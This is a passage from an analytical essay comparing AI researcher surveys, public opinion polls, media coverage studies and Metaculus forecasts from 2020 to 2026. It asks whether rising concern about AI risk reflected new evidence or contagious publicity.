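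The 2023 answer of 2047 was a sharp change from 2022, but an earlier group of experts had given a similar date. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which the median expert gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance of arriving by around 2040 to 2050. That survey had different respondents, so the two results aren't strictly comparable.

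### Shorter timelines without more fear

If researchers were updating on what the new models could do, timelines should have shortened most for the abilities those models had displayed, and the results fit this fairly well. Grace and colleagues tested how each task's expected date changed among the half of respondents who were asked to name years for given probabilities. The date for writing a bestselling novel moved about six years earlier, for giving good answers to questions that have no settled answer five years, and for transcribing noisy speech nearly three. The dates for folding laundry, assembling LEGO and winning at the computer game StarCraft each moved by less than a year. Seven of the 32 tasks moved earlier by more than chance would readily explain, and five of those seven involve language. One of the other two is a robot outrunning the fastest people over five kilometres, which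 there was no obvious reason to expect sooner because of ChatGPT.

Someone who had only read headlines about eloquent chatbots might also have predicted earlier dates for the writing tasks, so the pattern doesn't prove that researchers were responding to new evidence. But a general mood of alarm spreading among colleagues would probably have brought the laundry forecast forward too.

Forecasts for individual tasks moved by one year on average, while the forecast for high-level machine intelligence, which covers every task, moved by 13. A sceptic might say that a question about every task may invite loose speculation, which was common in 2023. A more charitable explanation is that high-level machine intelligence depends on the hardest tasks and on whether one method can handle many kinds of work, and GPT-4 was evidence about the latter. The surveys don't show which explanation is right.

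Contagious fear explains these results poorly. The respondents had just lived through the heaviest coverage of AI risk to date, so an availability cascade should have raised their estimates of the danger, but the estimates did not rise. Most researchers apparently also felt free to disagree with the public. In 2023, 55 per cent of those who answered a question on the subject thought that people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research, compared with 59 per cent in 2022.

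Greater willingness to speak publicly fits the evidence better, because many researchers were already worried in 2022. In a survey that year, months before ChatGPT, nearly half of respondents gave an "extremely bad" outcome at least a 10 per cent chance. That concern could have justified signing a letter in 2023. But AI Impacts did not ask respondents whether they would voice such views in public, and its data don't show who later did.

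The surveys could also have missed a contagion that affected few people. If one researcher in twenty caught the fear and raised their estimate by 20 percentage points, while nobody else changed theirs, the average would rise by one point, too little for these surveys to detect. Yet one in twenty of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2023 is about 1,000 people, enough to sign an open letter and give a year of newspaper interviews. The results rule out a large, general rise in fear among published researchers, but they show little about the few who made the news and nothing about the public.

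### How urgency can rise while the probability does not

Researchers expected such powerful machines much sooner but did not become more afraid of them. Part of the explanation is that the risk questions AI Impacts asked in both years had no deadline.

Suppose a researcher is sure that high-level machine intelligence will arrive eventually, and thinks it carries a 6 per cent risk of catastrophe no matter when it arrives. She first gives it a 30 per cent chance of arriving within 25 years, so the risk from machines that arrive in that period is 1.8 per cent. After GPT-4 comes out, she raises that chance to 50 per cent. The risk from machines that arrive within 25 years rises by two-thirds, to 3 per cent, but her answer to the survey is still 6 per cent.

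A nearer date also leaves less time for delay. If developing a reliable way to control such machines would take 20 years, people who expect them in 37 years, the 2022 average, can wait 17 years to start, while people who expect them in 24 years, the 2023 average, can wait only four. A researcher could therefore say nothing in 2022 and sign a letter in 2023 without having changed their estimate of the danger.

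Less time to prepare should make a bad outcome somewhat more likely, so the flat estimates still need explaining. Some researchers may have found the new chatbots easier to steer than they had expected, or may have hoped that governments' new interest would lead to better safeguards. The surveys don't test either explanation.

Shorter timelines did not persuade most researchers that AI should slow down. In 2023, 35 per cent said a slower pace over the next five years would make them most optimistic, while 39 per cent chose a faster one. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported a newer survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. Choosing a preferred pace is different from backing a halt, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that much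 of the shift in researchers' views came after 2023. AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024 that could help to date the shift, but in October 2025 Grace still described the results as "coming soon" in AI Impacts' *FAQ*.

### Weak points in the comparison

AI Impacts did not follow the same people from one year to the next. If half the field had become more frightened and the other half calmer, the averages could have stayed the same. Medians are especially insensitive to small changes because people tend to answer in round numbers. Someone whose estimate moves from 5 to 6 per cent may well write 5 both times.

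The 2022 samples for the direct questions were also small, with 149 answers to the general version and 162 to the loss-of-control version. Given the spread of answers in the preprint, the combined results are compatible with anything from a fall of about 3 percentage points to a rise of about 3, on starting averages of 16 and 20 per cent. The samples were large enough to reveal a doubling of these averages, but not an increase of a tenth.

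The fall in "extremely bad" answers comes from larger samples, 559 people in 2022 and 2,704 in 2023, and a drop from 48 to 38 per cent is too big to be sampling error. But missing answers could still explain it. Only 73 per cent of respondents finished the 2022 survey, compared with 95 per cent in 2023, and 179 of the 738 people in the 2022 survey have no usable answer to this question. If all 179 would have given "extremely bad" less than 10 per cent, the true share in 2022 was about 36 per cent, slightly lower than in 2023. That assumption is extreme, but it is safer to conclude that the share did not rise much than that it fell.

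The change of venues matters less. More than half of the 2023 respondents had published at NeurIPS or ICML, and Grace and colleagues found that this group's dates for high-level machine intelligence differed by about three months from those of respondents from the added venues. The added venues therefore can't account for a 13-year shift.

Respondents' answers depended heavily on how questions were worded. Machines that can do every task could presumably do every job, yet respondents in 2023 put full automation of labour 69 years later than high-level machine intelligence. The half of respondents who were given probabilities and asked for years put a 50% chance 17 years away, while those who were given years and asked for probabilities put it 34 years away. Answers about risk were also inconsistent. Extinction through loss of control is one kind of extinction through AI, so it can't be more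 likely than extinction through AI overall, but respondents gave it a higher median probability.

The analyst's choices also affect the forecast. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) pooled the 2023 answers about tasks and occupations and took the median forecast instead of the mean, which moved the even-chance date from 2047 to 2073. Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that the median is the better choice, and is more concerned that a single date hides how much experts disagree. The middle half of them put the chance of full automation by 2048 between 1 and 60 per cent.

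These effects are too large for 2047 or 5 per cent to count as a measurement of the future. The comparison between years is more reliable, because AI Impacts repeated the same wordings and a biased question should distort the answers in a similar way each time. Even the framing that produces later dates gave 34 years in 2023, down from 37 years for both framings together in 2022.

### Objections to the questions, and Grace's replies

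Several researchers objected to the 2023 survey in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He thought many questions took the viewpoint of an "AI-doomer", and he disliked having to assume that high-level machine intelligence will be built. He also doubted that most respondents were analyzing the risk carefully. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part but regretted it, because the survey asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen.

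The assumption that Dietterich disliked does limit what the answers mean, because someone who thinks such machines are impossible can still hypothetically give an "extremely bad" outcome a 10 per cent chance. But the direct questions about extinction-level risk did not include that assumption, and their medians were no lower. Van Erven's complaint is harder to answer, and Grace concedes part of it. The questions combine extinction with permanent disempowerment, so it is unclear which catastrophes respondents had in mind, and she suspects that many were not thinking of literal extinction.

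Other critics worry about who took part. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, told Scientific American that senior people with full inboxes would ignore the invitation, and that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were indeed only 69 per cent as likely to respond as authors in general. But 59 per cent of those who did respond gave an "extremely bad" outcome at least a 5 per cent chance, compared with 58 per cent of all respondents. Adding ethics conferences might well have changed the answers, since some of their attendees think talk of extinction distracts from present harms.

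Worried people may also have been more likely to take part. Grace replies in the AI Impacts FAQ that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and that hardly anyone left on reaching the questions about extinction. Only about a tenth of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Those who had given it little or no thought still gave a median extinction-level risk of 5 per cent, so the figure was not produced by people with a special interest in the subject. None of this shows what the 85 per cent who never replied believe. In a tiny follow-up to the 2024 survey, two of twelve people who had declined said they wanted to avoid the effects they expected such research to have.

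Critics have also pointed out that the funders include organisations that campaign on extinction risk. Grace answers that money for this kind of work is easy to find, and that much of it was used to pay respondents in order to get a less biased sample. Funder bias also would not easily explain why the researchers' concern did not rise in 2023, when alarm about AI grew more widely.

The most awkward objection is that people may write "5 per cent" when they mean something far smaller. In a study that Grace discusses, college graduates gave estimates of extinction risk nearly a million times lower after seeing examples of rare events, such as the 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. Grace argues that someone whose real estimate was one in a million would more naturally enter 0 or 1 than 5. That is reasonable, but it doesn't show that people who entered 5 had a firm basis for the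 number. Like most of these criticisms, the objection casts more doubt on the reported level of concern than on the finding that the level stayed the same.

### How the forecasts have fared

The 2023 respondents gave AI an even chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem by 2050. The question gave as examples the Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar reward. AI proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026, about 24 years ahead of that date. The question required a solution "without more input from humans", so whether the proof strictly counts depends on how much guidance the researchers gave, though no plausible amount would make 2050 an accurate forecast.

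If the chance were the same every year, a forecast of even odds by 2050 would imply about an 8 per cent chance of success by November 2026. Someone who had expected much faster progress might have said 40 per cent. The proof therefore favours the faster forecast with a likelihood ratio of 5.

Experts still disagreed about this two years after the survey. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a quarter of the experts in a 2025 survey gave AI an 81 per cent chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and another quarter gave it 30 per cent. The first group's estimate was 2.7 times the second's.

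The result supports the researchers who shortened their timelines in 2023, although they had not shortened them for mathematics. They expected AI to take 22 years to produce publishable theorems, and Grace and colleagues found that this estimate had barely changed since 2022. Respondents also expected AI to write a bestselling novel some 20 years before it could solve a famous mathematical problem. They had noticed that machines were improving quickly, but they badly underestimated the speed in mathematics. Concern that merely spread from person to person could have turned out right by luck, but hype does not easily explain an underestimate of progress.

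The proof is much weaker evidence about the risk. A machine that can prove the Riemann hypothesis is about equally likely whether or not people can control such machines, so the likelihood ratio on that question is close to 1. The proof does change how much time there is to find out. It is also a reason to put less trust in the respondents' estimate of 5 per cent, since people who misjudged a date by decades may have misjudged the danger too, but it doesn't indicate whether that estimate is too high or too low.

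## Compare public polls before, during and after 2023

AI researchers were no more afraid in late 2023 than in 2022, but the American public had become much warier. In December 2022, 38 per cent of adults said the growing use of AI made them more concerned than excited. By August 2023, 52 per cent did. Comparable polls can help show whether those people had learned something or picked up other people's worry.

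### What makes two polls comparable

Pollsters can measure a change in opinion only by asking similar groups of people the same question at least twice. Our World in Data notes that this is rarely done for AI and that most surveys on the subject are conducted only once.

On 3 April 2023 the polling company YouGov asked Americans about the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute had just called for, and 69 per cent supported it. About a week later YouGov asked a new sample the same question, and 61 per cent supported the pause. Support may have fallen, but the drop may also mean very little, because the second time YouGov asked about extinction first, surveyed only citizens and gave that wording to only about a third of 1,000 people.

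Sampling error is also larger for the difference between two polls than for either poll alone. If each poll has a margin of error of 4 percentage points, the difference has a margin of about 5.7 points (4 times the square root of 2), so a rise from 37 to 43 per cent only just exceeds that margin.

It also helps to know which days people answered, because a poll dated only "March 2023" could have been taken before GPT-4 came out, after the pause letter, or in the eight days between them.

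### A jump in 2023, then a plateau

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, has the most useful series. Its *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) lists American adults' answers since 2021, and its *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) breaks them down by age. The last two columns of the table give the share of each age group that was more concerned than excited about AI.

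| Dates of survey | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned | Aged 18–29 | Aged 50–64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% | 31% | 41% |
| 12–18 December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% | 29% | 43% |
| 31 July–6 August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% | 42% | 59% |
| 12–18 August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% | 39% | 56% |
| 9–15 June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% | 47% | 52% |
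| 22–28 June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% | 55% | 47% |

Pew's 2021 question described AI as computer programs that learn to do human tasks, but Pew later changed that wording. It has also interviewed some people by telephone since the second half of 2024. Neither change affects the jump between December 2022 and August 2023, because both surveys used the same wording and took place entirely online.

The December survey began 12 days after ChatGPT's release and found opinion unchanged from a year earlier. Few people had tried the chatbot by then. Even if its first million users had all been American adults, they would have been only about one adult in 260. The survey therefore can't separate the effect of evidence from that of publicity, since neither had reached most people. But it does show that worry was not already rising before the release, and that the whole rise came in the seven and a half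 months after the survey.

This rise reflects a change in what people privately felt. A new willingness to admit long-hidden worry is a poor explanation, because people answered Pew's questionnaire alone and online. Anyone already worried in December had little reason to hide it.

After August 2023, total concern hardly changed for three years, while AI systems became far more capable. Concern should have kept growing if people were responding only to AI's capabilities, and it should have faded whenever the news moved on if they were responding only to coverage. An information cascade would explain why concern rose partway and then stopped, but steady news about new models should have disrupted the cascade.

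Poll results could have plateaued even if people were updating on evidence. Someone who concluded in 2023 that AI would improve quickly had no reason to become more worried when it did. Pew's question is also coarse, so a person who went from uneasy in 2023 to terrified in 2026 would have given the same answer both times.

Answers to other poll questions did change in those years. YouGov (2025) found that the share of Americans who expected AI to have a bad effect on society rose from 34 per cent in December 2024 to 47 per cent in June 2025, and YouGov's *AI* (2026) put it at 46 per cent the following spring. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40 per cent in 2023 to 31 per cent in 2025, then rose to 39 per cent in 2026. So Pew's results stayed flat partly because of what Pew asked.

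The overall figure also hides opposite changes in two age groups. Between 2023 and 2026 concern rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 points among those aged 50 to 64. Expected job losses may explain the rise among the young. In 2024, 61 per cent of them expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, and two years later 73 per cent did. But people aged 50 to 64 also became slightly more likely to expect job losses, from 69 to 72 per cent, while their concern fell. Perhaps the prospect worries them less because many expect to retire before it affects them.

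### Studies from before and after ChatGPT

Pew asked about AI in daily life, so respondents could have been thinking of anything from spam to extinction. Three academic teams asked more specific questions before and after ChatGPT's release.

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 524 elected officials from American counties, cities and townships in the spring of 2022 and 504 about a year later. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,514 Swiss adults in January and February 2022 and 1,488 in July and August 2023. The Swiss survey asked whether it would be acceptable for an AI system to make each of seven decisions, such as whether to grant a loan, stop a patient's therapy or release a prisoner. It also asked how much control people should keep. The Swiss figures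 in the table are averages over the seven decisions.

| Study | Answer | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hatz and colleagues | AI's overall effect up to 2100 will be negative | 35% | 55% |
| Hatz and colleagues | AI's overall effect up to 2100 will be positive | 37% | 22% |
| Hatz and colleagues | Government should regulate AI: all officials | 56% | 74% |
| Hatz and colleagues | Government should regulate AI: Republicans | 43% | 68% |
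| Hatz and colleagues | Government should regulate AI: Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| Baumann and colleagues | AI decision "not acceptable at all" | 24% | 30% |
| Baumann and colleagues | Only a human should decide | 18% | 26% |

The officials' opinions changed a great deal, even though 57 per cent across the two surveys thought it unlikely that their local government would have to make policy on AI in the next few years, and 52 per cent did not feel well enough informed to make decisions about it. These results are more consistent with officials following the public mood than with officials carefully studying what the new models could do. But a layperson can reasonably change their mind after ten minutes with a chatbot.

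Support for regulation rose in both parties. The raw increase was much larger among Republicans, but fewer Democrats were left to persuade. Republicans closed 44 per cent of the gap between their 2022 figure and full support, and Democrats closed 36 per cent. Officials of both parties also had similar expectations of AI's effects, which suggests that they were responding to the same news or evidence rather than taking their opinions from party leaders.

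The Swiss change was smaller, and much of it was existing opposition growing stronger. The share who found AI decisions unacceptable to any degree rose by about 5 points, from 47 to 52 per cent, while the share who chose the strongest objection rose by 6 points.

Fear of superhuman machines probably doesn't explain the Swiss change, because Baumann and colleagues told everyone to think of AI in current use and its obvious further developments, and to leave aside "unrealistic systems that surpass human intelligence". ChatGPT also provided no direct evidence about software that assesses loans or prisoners. Alarm about chatbots may have spread to unrelated technology, as an availability cascade would predict. But a chatbot that confidently invents facts also gives people some reason to distrust other automated decisions, and 45 per cent of those surveyed in 2023 had tried ChatGPT.

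*Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) came closer to measuring the fear of machines escaping control. Its AI, Morality, and Sentience survey (AIMS) questioned 1,232 American adults in November and December 2021 and a new sample of 1,169 in April and May 2023. The second group felt significantly more threatened by AI, attributed more of a mind to it and expected sentient AI sooner. In 2023, 63 per cent supported a ban on AI smarter than humans, and one in five believed that some AI systems were already sentient. People probably believed this partly because chatbots sound human. If so, they were reacting to the machines themselves, though not necessarily drawing the right conclusion.

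None of these studies can separate the effect of ChatGPT from that of later events. ChatGPT, GPT-4, the pause letter and the press coverage of all three came between each team's surveys. The AIMS surveys also fell on either side of the summer of 2022, when the Google engineer Blake Lemoine argued publicly that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. Hatz and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out other influences.

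People alarmed by trying a chatbot and people who had only read the headlines could give identical answers, so polling more people would not separate the two groups. Monthly polls would help if the chatbot and the headlines had arrived at different times. Otherwise the pollster has to ask people what they have tried and what they have read.

### What Britons named as a cause of extinction

YouGov has asked Britons to choose, from a list, up to three causes most likely to lead to human extinction. "Robots/artificial intelligence" was chosen by 5 per cent in 2016, 7 per cent in February 2022 and 17 per cent in a survey that YouGov (2023) published soon after the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. No other cause gained in the 15 months between the last two surveys. Yet the share of Britons who expected human extinction in their own lifetimes stayed between 9 and 11 per cent.

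These two results are compatible because a pick-three question records only which three threats a person ranks highest. Suppose a man gives nuclear war a 2 per cent chance of ending humanity, climate change 1 per cent, a pandemic 0.5 per cent and AI 0.04 per cent. If he raises AI tenfold to 0.4 per cent, it still misses his top three. If he then reads something reassuring about vaccines and lowers the pandemic to 0.3 per cent, AI enters his top three, although his estimate for AI is still 0.4 per cent.

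Few people know such numbers, so most respondents probably choose whatever comes to mind. YouGov found that 43 per cent of Britons chose nuclear war in January 2022, and 61 per cent did after Russia invaded Ukraine the following month. The figures for other causes hardly changed. A question whose answers can move by 18 points within weeks mostly measures salience, although some of the increase was a sensible response because the invasion did make nuclear war somewhat more likely.

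Heavy coverage doesn't always have this effect. Covid-19 was probably the most heavily reported event of the century so far, yet the share of Britons who named a pandemic rose only from 27 per cent in 2016 to 30 per cent in January 2022, a change YouGov describes as within the margin of error. People seem to have taken into account that Covid-19 killed millions without coming close to ending humanity. Their support for government planning against pandemics rose more, by 11 points.

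Support for planning against threats from robots and AI rose even more, from 27 per cent in 2016 to 43 per cent in January 2022 and 64 per cent in 2023. So 16 of the 37 points came before ChatGPT, when far fewer newspapers were writing about AI. Chatbots and open letters sped up a change that was already under way in Britain, at least on this question.

The result was similar two years later. When YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked the same pick-three question in August 2025, 16 per cent of Americans chose AI. Republicans chose it more often than Democrats, by 18 per cent to 12, but they weren't necessarily more afraid of it. Among Democrats, 56 per cent used one of their three choices on climate change, compared with 12 per cent of Republicans, which left Democrats fewer choices for other issues.

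### American concern about extinction

YouGov has also asked Americans how concerned they are that AI could wipe out humanity, without listing other threats. In June 2025, 43 per cent said they were very or somewhat concerned. Two months later, when the question included other threats, only 16 per cent named AI as a likely cause of extinction.

| Dates of survey | People asked | Very or somewhat concerned |
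|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 adults | 46% |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 adult citizens | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 adults | 43% |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 adults | 36% |
| 5–7 March 2025 | 1,132 adult citizens | 37% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 adult citizens | 43% |

The November 2023 figure is from YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023). The lowest is from MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*, which reported a survey with the same wording. YouGov has alternated between sampling all adults and sampling citizens, including in March 2025, in an earlier survey also called *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

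The series began 12 days after the date on the pause letter, so it can show whether concern about extinction lasted but not whether it rose in 2023. The fall from 46 to 36 per cent is too large to be chance. The later rise of 6 points is close to the limit of what chance could produce, but answers to other questions also became more negative in 2025, which makes the rise more believable.

AI did not become less capable between 2023 and 2024, so the dip in concern is hard to explain by changes in what AI could do. An availability cascade fits better, because vivid stories fade from memory. But people had also used chatbots for a year and a half without disaster, which is slight evidence that the danger is smaller or further off than they had feared. Concern would fall under either explanation, so we can't distinguish between them from these polls alone.

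YouGov checked whether its own questions had caused the alarm. In the first April poll, people read about "profound risks to society and humanity" before the question about extinction. In the second, YouGov removed that prompt, listed eight other possible causes of extinction beside AI and let people say that AI could not possibly end humanity, which 10 per cent did. The share of people concerned about AI was still 46 per cent. AI ranked fifth of the nine causes, behind nuclear weapons and world war (66 per cent each), a pandemic (53 per cent) and climate change (52 per cent).

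The answers are still a poor guide to how likely people think extinction is. Someone may be "very concerned" about an outcome they consider remote, because it would be so terrible. A quarter of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about an alien invasion. Naming a cause also evidently makes people more worried, since only 43 per cent in the same poll were concerned about the human race ending from any cause, fewer than were concerned about AI alone ending it.

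In April 2023, 63 per cent of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about extinction from AI, compared with 37 per cent of those who never used them. This gap would fit with people learning about the risk by using AI, but age could also explain much of it if frequent users were mostly young, since 60 per cent of adults under 30 were concerned, compared with 30 per cent of those over 64. People who never used AI were not just less worried in general, because 69 per cent of them were concerned about nuclear weapons, compared with 70 per cent of frequent users.

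By September 2026 a political divide had opened. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent in September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 per cent. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53 per cent of Democrats and 29 per cent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious that same month.

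Evidence that everyone can see should have moved both sides if they interpreted it the same way. A 19-point change on one side and almost none on the other suggests that people were also influenced by their own political camp. But liberals may have had a separate reason to worry if they had come to trust the companies and the government less, because the danger of a powerful machine depends partly on who controls it. Either way, the divide developed in later years, so it is weak evidence about 2023, when the views of local officials in both parties shifted together.

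Two other figures from 2026 don't belong in this series because they come from different questions. Early that year YouGov found 41 per cent concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, which could include nuclear weapons. In September, amid a surge of attention to AI, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 73 per cent concerned about a potential threat to human survival. Adding these figures after the 43 per cent of June 2025 would show a small dip and then a sharp rise, but much of that change could come from the different wording.

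### Belief without priority

Many people who say that AI may end humanity do not treat it as a top issue. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reported a survey of 3,008 registered voters from 29 May to 3 June 2026. It found that 27 per cent thought human extinction because of AI was likely, but only 6 per cent named AI as one of their two most important issues. Of all the voters surveyed, 25 per cent thought extinction was likely but did not name AI.

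That leaves about 2 per cent of voters who both chose AI as a top issue and thought it likely to cause extinction. So only about a third of those who chose AI thought extinction likely, not much more than among voters in general. Rounding makes this estimate rough, but most people who chose AI were apparently thinking of something else, such as jobs.

A voter can, without contradiction, believe in a distant catastrophe and care more about this month's rent. Some voters may also think that no politician could prevent it. But the 27 per cent figure probably overstates how many people firmly believe in it. In YouGov's poll of April 2023, a quarter of Americans said an alien invasion was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, so people will call a catastrophe "likely" without having thought much about it.

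Many voters already expect AI to cause extinction but do not treat it as a leading issue, so concern could surge later without anyone raising their estimate of the danger. If an event made AI a leading issue for half of the voters who expect extinction, the share who put it in their top two would roughly triple, from 6 to about 19 per cent. Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, thinks the danger will stay theoretical for voters until they see AI's effects in their own lives. The survey offers some support for this, since voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, which The Argument describes as the two most exposed to AI.

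## Set the dates of new evidence against the dates of publicity

Dates offer a way to investigate whether concern rose because of evidence or publicity, which polls taken months apart can't show. Some of the evidence about what AI could do appeared in technical papers well before most people heard of it. If people were responding to evidence, those who followed the research should have changed their forecasts when the papers came out, mainly in 2022. Everyone else should have changed their minds later, when they learned of the evidence by using a chatbot or reading a newspaper. If publicity drove both groups, both should have changed their views from December 2022 onwards.

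### When the evidence appeared

| Date | Evidence | Who could examine it |
|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | OpenAI's GPT-3 writes fluent paragraphs on request | Readers of the paper, and users OpenAI approved |
| Spring 2022 | Google's PaLM does better than GPT-3 with more computing power; DeepMind's Chinchilla gets more out of the same computing power | Readers of the papers, and the companies' staff |
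| May 2022 | DeepMind's Gato chats, plays video games and controls a robot arm with a single network | Readers of the paper, and DeepMind staff |
| June 2022 | Google's Minerva, built on PaLM, solves hard mathematics problems | Readers of the paper, and Google staff |
| August 2022 | OpenAI finishes training GPT-4 | OpenAI staff and invited testers |
| 30 November 2022 | ChatGPT | Anyone with a browser |
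| 14 March 2023 | GPT-4 | Paying users, and anyone who read its exam results |

PaLM interested specialists because it worked in much the same way as GPT-3. Alexander writes in *Through a Glass Darkly* that it appeared to confirm *scaling laws*, which relate a model's performance to the computing power used to train it. If these laws held, a company could get a more capable model by spending more on computing power, without waiting for a new idea.

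The jump in mathematics was larger. On MATH, a standard test of problems from school competitions, earlier models had solved about 7 per cent and Minerva solved about half. In September 2022, two months before ChatGPT was released, the forum essay *Why I think strong general AI is coming soon* discussed PaLM, Minerva, Chinchilla and Gato in arguing for an early date.

### When the attention arrived

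Hardly any of this reached the public at the time. *Public Perception of Generative AI on Twitter* (Miyazaki, Murayama and colleagues, 2023) covers about 3 million English-language tweets that named a generative AI tool between January 2019 and 26 March 2023. GPT-3 drew about 237,000 tweets in nearly three years, GPT-4 drew 245,000 in its first twelve days, and ChatGPT drew 1.75 million in under four months.

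In a random tenth of all tweets, the number of people using an AI hashtag each week stayed roughly level from May 2020 until about December 2022, then climbed fast. Google searches for AI followed the same pattern. Neither changed visibly when the papers of spring 2022 came out.

Miyazaki and colleagues compared 3,000 users' tweets about AI in the 60 days before and after each person first mentioned a generative AI tool. More of them tweeted about AI afterwards, but their tweets were no more negative on average. Tone is a crude measure of concern, since someone who enjoys ChatGPT may also fear what comes after it. The data also end four days after the date on the pause letter.

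The press became gloomier about AI after ChatGPT's launch, but the volume of coverage changed much more. In the study by Ryazanov and colleagues, the 18 news sites published an average of 132 articles a month that mentioned AI in the six months before the launch and 842 a month in the six months after. That is 6.4 times as many, although the study's summary gives the rise as tenfold. The share of these articles with at least one danger-related expression rose from 37.7 to 44.8 per cent, a factor of 1.2. Together, these changes raised the number of such articles from about 50 a month to about 377, a factor of 7.6.

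Within the danger-related sentences, however, AI's role changed a great deal. Ryazanov and colleagues used software to label each sentence by the kind of situation it described, such as a warning. Two people then read 200 danger-related sentences from each half-year and judged whether AI was the source of the danger, a defence against it or neither. One reader judged AI to be the source in 35 per cent of the earlier sentences and 64 per cent of the later ones, and the other in 31 and 67.5 per cent. Both increases are well beyond sampling error.

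Much of the increase concerned practical harms such as fraud. Mentions of vague or very broad threats from AI also rose, from 13 to 28 per cent of the sentences by one reader's count. The researchers found the articles through Google, which may favour recent pages and so exaggerate the growth. The later half-year they studied also runs to the end of May 2023, so it mixes the response to ChatGPT with the response to GPT-4, the pause letter and Hinton's departure from Google.

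Swedish opinion pages show more clearly which dangers people were writing about. In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) started with 318 opinion pieces from 2000 to October 2023 that mentioned AI. They kept the 74 that were really about AI and divided them among three readers, an economist, a computer scientist and a political scientist. Each reader decided whether a piece's main argument concerned a present or near-term risk, a long-term or existential one, or no risk at all.

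The number of pieces rose sharply from January 2023, two months before GPT-4 and the pause letter, and the increase was greatest for near-term risks. Only 11 of the 74 pieces dealt with long-term risk. Computer scientists wrote none of those 11, although they often wrote about near-term risk, and one mathematician wrote or co-wrote four of them. If technical evidence had alarmed Swedish experts about extinction, computer scientists should have been well placed to say so. But the few people who write for newspapers are self-selected, and only one reader sorted each article, so the study could not check how consistent the readers were.

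In both studies, the first wave of publicity was largely about cheating, fraud and bias, so a sudden rise in fear of extinction early in 2023 would be hard to attribute to it.

### When the forecasters moved

Metaculus is a website where people forecast events and earn points for accuracy. In *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), its users forecast when a single system will be able to hold a conversation well enough to pass for human, do well on a school mathematics exam, interpret ambiguous sentences and explore every room of a difficult video game. Another question has harder criteria, requiring a system to withstand two hours of questioning by people trying to expose it, show expert knowledge and control a robot skilfully. Both questions are about when such systems will arrive, not how dangerous they will be.

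Several people recorded the forecasts as they changed. The table combines readings from Leong's *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* (2022) and its comments, *The end of the world is getting nearer* (2022), *What are the numbers in mind for the super-short AGI timelines*, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, and The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. The last row is from Metaculus itself. A dash means that none of these sources gives a reading.

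| When people read the forecast | Easier question | Harder question |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | – |
| August 2020, after GPT-3 | 2032 | – |
| October 2021 | 2047 | – |
| Early spring 2022 | 2042 | 2057 |
| 12 April 2022, after PaLM | 2036 | – |
| 20 April 2022 | February 2032 | 2045 |
| 19 June 2022, after Gato | January 2029 | – |
| 31 October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 |
| 9 December 2022, after ChatGPT | October 2027 | – |
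| Spring 2023, after GPT-4 | January 2026 | October 2031 |
| 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

Most of the change in the forecasts came before the publicity. Between early spring 2022 and spring 2023, the easier forecast moved 16 years closer, 14 of them before ChatGPT, and the harder one moved 26 years closer, 17 of them before ChatGPT. Roser (2023), writing in November 2022, already noted in *Here's how experts see AI developing over the coming years* that the forecasters had shortened their timelines by about a decade that spring, so hindsight has not distorted the picture. Roser also reported that Ajeya Cotra, who studied the question for the foundation Open Philanthropy, had moved her central date ten years earlier, to 2040.

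Alexander concluded in June 2023 that neither ChatGPT nor GPT-4 had affected the easier forecast much. The change was small in years but large relative to the time remaining, since forecasters in spring 2023 expected to wait less than three years instead of about five. The harder forecast moved nine years in those months. So even people who followed the research apparently learned something from the public releases, or were influenced by the excitement.

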